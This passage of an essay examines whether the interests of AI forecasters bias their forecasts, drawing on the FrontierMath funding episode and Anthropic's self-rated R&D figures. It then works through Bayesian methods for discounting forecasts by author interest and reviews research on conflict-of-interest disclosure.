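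Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can grow while its topics narrow. The accusation resembles the gabapentin case, in which internal documents showed that the drug's maker had planned to publish only favorable trials. Nobody has produced comparable documents about OpenAI or identified a finished study that it withheld. Departing employees' accounts are evidence of pressure, but they don't show that any published number was wrong.

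Cunningham then joined METR and led a September 2026 paper on AI self-improvement. He chose his new employer and took up a different question, so his move is better evidence of which researchers join which employers than of how an employer changes a forecast.

### Who pays for the test and who marks it

Forecasters rely on benchmarks, so a company could also shape forecasts by influencing the benchmarks. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

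Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier and admitted that it should have pushed harder to do so. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set hidden from the company. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April, it scored about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. A forecaster who had extrapolated from 25 percent would have started from a figure that ordinary users could not reproduce, though the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

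In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's work on AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models did the rating. A high figure helps Anthropic market Claude and supports its warnings about how fast AI is improving.

A biased rater could greatly inflate the reported figure. If Claude led 15 percent of the work and the rater wrongly credited it with 13 percent of the rest, the rater would report 26 percent (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.13). But a rater that made this mistake all along would also have reported at least 13 percent in February. The February figure was low, so a constant bias is unlikely to explain the increase, as long as Anthropic used the same rater and the same kinds of tasks throughout. A bias that grew as Claude took on more visible work would be harder to rule out. Outsiders could check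 by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

### Which patterns from other fields appear here

Nobody has yet shown that an AI forecaster's employer or funder changed a forecast. There is less evidence than in drug research or finance, and some of it points the other way.

| Pattern found elsewhere | Evidence on AI forecasts |
|---|---|
| Results differ by employer, as with central bankers on bond buying | Laboratory leaders forecast faster progress than expert panels, but the panels found no clear difference between industry staff and others |
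| The gap remains when both sides model the same thing, as with drugs assessed in England | Productivity estimates differ widely, and a few inputs explain most of the gap between Acemoglu and Anthropic. Nobody has shown that interests determined the inputs |
| Errors favor the forecaster, as with rail passengers | *AI 2027* was too fast, as its authors' worries would suggest, while expert panels with no common interest were too slow |
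| Results change with the paymaster, as with S&P's ratings | No comparable test exists |
| Sponsors withhold unfavorable results, as with gabapentin | Former OpenAI staff and anonymous sources allege pressure, and OpenAI denies it |
| Enthusiasts choose the field, as with analysts who cover companies they like | Old predictions by AGI researchers fit this, but they also fit expertise and overoptimism about one's own projects |

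Strong beliefs alone could still shift AI forecasts, as they seem to shift the results of psychotherapy trials. The laboratory leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, so their forecasts can soon be checked. If they prove far too early and the panels' later dates prove about right, that would be the first clear error in the direction of the laboratories' interests.

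## How much to discount a forecast for its author's interest

Readers usually have to decide how much to trust an AI company's forecast, a drug maker's model or a ministry's budget long before anyone can check it. If they doubt it because of who produced it, they may be accused of the fallacy of judging a claim by its source instead of the argument for it.

Readers are wrong to treat an author's interest as proof of error, since an oil company can forecast oil demand correctly. They are also wrong to dismiss an argument because of its author's interest when they could have checked it. If a company publishes a mathematical proof, for example, a reader can check whether each step is valid, whoever wrote it.

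Readers can rarely check a forecast from start to finish. They have to trust that the author chose the data fairly and didn't discard versions of the model with unwelcome results. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the author has a stake in the result, as one would ask of a witness. Such an interest is a reason to adjust a forecast, including one the reader likes, by an amount that depends on the likely size of the bias.

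### The adjustment

A simple model splits a reported number into three parts:

reported value = truth + bias + noise

Bias is the error that an author's interest or convictions tend to add, and noise is random error. Suppose a software company forecasts that its product will raise office workers' output by 5 percent, while earlier studies led a reader to expect 2 percent. Her estimate and the noise in the company's forecast each have a variance of 1. Variance is the square of the typical error, so her estimate is typically off by about one percentage point. If she ignores bias, she should give the two figures equal weight and expect their average, 3.5 percent.

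Now suppose she expects the company to exaggerate by 1 point, with a variance of 1. In other words, she thinks the exaggeration is about twice as likely to be between 0 and 2 points as outside that range. She first subtracts the expected bias, which lowers the report from 5 to 4. She then adds the two variances, which gives the report a variance of 2. Finally she weights each figure by 1 divided by its variance:

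(1 × 2 + ½ × 4) ÷ (1 + ½) ≈ 2.7

The forecast still raises her estimate from 2 to 2.7. Subtracting the expected bias accounts for 0.5 of the drop from 3.5 to 2.7, and her uncertainty about the bias accounts for the other 0.3.

A mildly favorable forecast can count against the product. If the company had forecast only 2.5, the adjusted figure would be 1.5 and her estimate would fall to about 1.8, because she expected a higher forecast from a seller.

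A reader who has already replaced the company's generous assumptions with her own has removed much of the exaggeration. She should expect a smaller bias in what remains and discount it less, or she will subtract the same bias twice.

### Ten forecasts from the same camp

Suppose ten software companies publish forecasts that average 5 percent. Averaging them reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.1. But if the companies all exaggerate for the same reason, the bias is the same in every forecast and averaging doesn't reduce it. The variance of the average is then 1.1, and the reader's estimate rises only to 2.95.

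| Number of forecasts averaging 5 | Estimate if she ignores bias | Estimate if the bias is shared | Estimate if each forecaster's bias varies separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.95 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

With a shared bias, her estimate can never rise above 3, no matter how many companies agree. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, use a similar additive model for medical studies. They note that when analysts take the size of a bias from past research, adding more biased studies can't remove the uncertainty about the studies' average bias.

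### Results an author would rather not report

Suppose a company reports only whether its product has a benefit, and it reports one 90 percent of the time when the benefit is real and 60 percent of the time when it is not. A report of a benefit then multiplies the odds that the benefit is real by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). A report of no benefit is four times as likely when there is none (0.4 ÷ 0.1), so it divides the odds by 4. A reader who started at 50 percent would move up to 60 percent after a report of a benefit and down to 20 percent after a report of no benefit.

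An independent author who is right 80 percent of the time would shift the odds by a factor of 4 in either direction. The company's interest makes its favorable forecasts nearly uninformative, but its unfavorable ones are as informative as an independent author's.

Readers seem to reason partly in this way. In a survey by Barrios and colleagues, economists read about a paper on whether access to abortion raises women's lifetime earnings. Their trust fell by 32 percent when they learned that a Republican donor had written a paper finding no effect, but rose when a Republican donor had found that access raised earnings. Trust in a study of a ride-sharing company fell by 27 percent if the results favored the industry and relied on its private data, but by only 13 percent if they went against the industry.

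Barrios and colleagues propose consistently discounting papers with conflicts of interest when they are used in literature reviews, court cases and academic promotions. They suggest their average discount of 39 percent as a starting benchmark. But a flat discount would also apply to results that go against the author's interest, where a discount is least justified.

The reader also has to identify the interest correctly. A company may admit a small flaw to make its larger claims more believable, and that admission counts for less than one that reduces its sales.

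### Two invented AI forecasts

Suppose an AI laboratory forecasts that AI will be able to do 50 percent of office tasks unaided in three years, and a group campaigning for safety rules forecasts 45 percent. Before seeing either forecast, a reader would have guessed 20 percent, with a typical error of 10 points. She thinks both organizations gain attention from forecasting fast progress, so she expects each forecast to be 10 points too high. She thinks the typical error in this estimate of their bias is 10 points, and that the noise in each forecast is also 10 points.

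If she ignored bias, her estimate would be about 38 percent. Allowing for bias, it is 29 percent if the two biases are unrelated and 27 percent if they are the same. Even if the organizations disagree bitterly about regulation, they could both err in the same direction on the pace of progress, so their agreement about it is weaker evidence than it looks.

The laboratory and the safety group may have conflicting interests on a question about danger. Suppose both forecast whether the laboratory's next model will be able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The laboratory would prefer the answer to be no, and the safety group would get more support if it were yes. The reader starts with a 50 percent probability of yes and assumes that each organization gives its preferred answer 90 percent of the time when that answer is right and 60 percent of the time when it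 is wrong.

| Laboratory's forecast | Safety group's forecast | Odds that the answer is yes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86% |
| No | No | 1 ÷ (4 × 1.5) = 1/6 | 14% |
| Yes | No | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 50% |

A reader learns a lot when two groups with opposed interests make the same forecast, provided their errors are independent, because one of them has forecast against its interest. She learns nothing when each group's forecast suits its own interest.

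This depends on her being right about which answer the laboratory's interest favors, and it could favor either. If the laboratory would forecast yes 40 percent of the time when the answer is yes and 30 percent of the time when it is no, a yes forecast from it would multiply the odds of yes by only about 1.3.

A reader has reason to account for a bias even if she doesn't know its direction. Suppose the software company in the earlier example is equally likely to exaggerate or understate, by an average of 1 point in either case, with a variance of 1 around that average. The bias then has a mean of zero and a variance of 2. The reader's estimate would be 2.75, almost the same as when she expected exaggeration.

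### Where the bias figure could come from

One way to estimate the discount is expert judgment. Turner and colleagues reanalyzed eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, which prevents an immune reaction that can harm later babies. Only one was a randomized trial. Four assessors reviewed each study's weaknesses and marked a range for how far each might have shifted the result.

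The adjustment moved the combined estimate by only about 10 percent, toward a larger benefit, but nearly tripled its variance. The evidence for the injection remained strong, and the four assessors' separate judgments gave similar results. Assessors may find it harder to agree on a politically divisive question. Turner and colleagues suggest that interested parties approve the assessors in advance.

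If a forecaster has a record, it is a better basis for estimating bias than a guess. Planners can similarly use the overruns on earlier railways to correct the estimated cost of a new one. Suppose the software company's last four forecasts were too high by 2, 1, 0 and 1 points. The average error is 1, as the reader assumed, but having four forecasts reduces the variance of her estimate of the bias from 1 to about 0.25. Her final estimate rises from 2.7 to 2.9 because she is less uncertain about the bias and can rely more on the forecast.

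Readers could also base the discount on the gap between sponsored and independent work in other fields, but that gap varies widely. Barrios and colleagues combined the results of 53 medical articles on industry funding. The odds ratio for a result that favored the sponsor was 1.26 in randomized trials, 2.09 in cost-effectiveness studies and 22.4 in observational studies. Part of each gap may come from sponsors choosing better products, so subtracting all of it could overcorrect.

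All three sources are weak for AI. Few AI forecasts have reached their target dates, and those that have were wrong in both directions. Experts from rival camps would probably give different ranges. A reader who expects the software company to exaggerate by 1 point, but with a variance of 4 instead of 1, would move her estimate only from 2 to about 2.3. With a long-range AI forecast, she may be right to stay close to her earlier estimate.

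Readers can also be biased when they choose the figure. Barrios and colleagues told economists that a paper on supermarket mergers was written by someone who had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company in a similar case. Trust fell by 39 percent among financial economists but by only 23 percent among specialists in industrial organization, the field that studies such mergers. When the paper was about stock trading and its author was a paid financial consultant, financial economists were the more forgiving group. Someone who works in AI should therefore ask a person outside the field to suggest a bias figure, preferably before either of them sees the forecast.

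### Does disclosure help?

The main argument for disclosure is that readers can only adjust for an interest they know about. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can also make advice worse. Students estimated the value of jars of coins after a brief look, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high.

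These advisers suggested $20.16 on average when the students didn't know about the incentive and $24.16 when they did. The true average was $18.16. After disclosure, the students discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions were $4 higher, and the students' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Cain and colleagues think advisers exaggerated more after disclosure because they felt entitled to and because they wanted to make up for the discount they expected.

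In the software example, the company would forecast 6 percent instead of 5 because it expects skepticism. A reader who still subtracts only 1 point would get 3.0 instead of 2.7.

Later experiments support the finding about advisers more than the one about the people they advise. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) again found that disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. A 2019 replication, in which advisers suggested house prices, found the same effect on advisers but little or no evidence that disclosure made the people they advised less accurate.

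How advisers respond to disclosure also depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought clients came first and increased it where they thought self-interest came first. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

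In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt the experiments in which disclosure worked well, because those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Disclosure can also lead people to distrust good advice, which Sah and Feiler (2020) call the "disclosure penalty" in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*.

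Most of these experiments involved advice to one person about one decision, whereas a published forecast has many readers, some of whom may have the time and skill to test it. Disclosure, if readers believe it, helps them decide which forecasts to test. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, 78 percent of economists said their own past disclosures had been adequate, but only 2 percent gave an unqualified yes when asked about economists in general.

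### What a reader can check

Readers have less need to guess at an author's bias if they check the forecast itself. The most useful check is to find which inputs affect the result most. In a sensitivity analysis, one or two inputs often make most of the difference, as they did for the productivity estimates of Acemoglu and Anthropic. Readers can then look for evidence on those inputs and ignore the rest.

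She should also ask whether other people can run the model. If the code and data are public, a rival can try different assumptions and report the results. A rival can't do this if the data are private, even when the author is honest. Barrios and colleagues found that 21 percent of the articles in a leading economics journal between 2019 and 2023 relied on data that the provider could refuse to share with other researchers. Forecasts based on an AI laboratory's internal records have the same weakness.

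Finally, she can check whether the author's past errors have been in the same direction. An unbiased forecaster would miss on the same side five times in a row only about 1 time in 16, provided that no single surprise caused several of the misses. She needs to count every forecast the author made, since authors are more likely to remind readers of their successes. An author with no record could start one by publishing a forecast for the next 12 months alongside the one for 2040.
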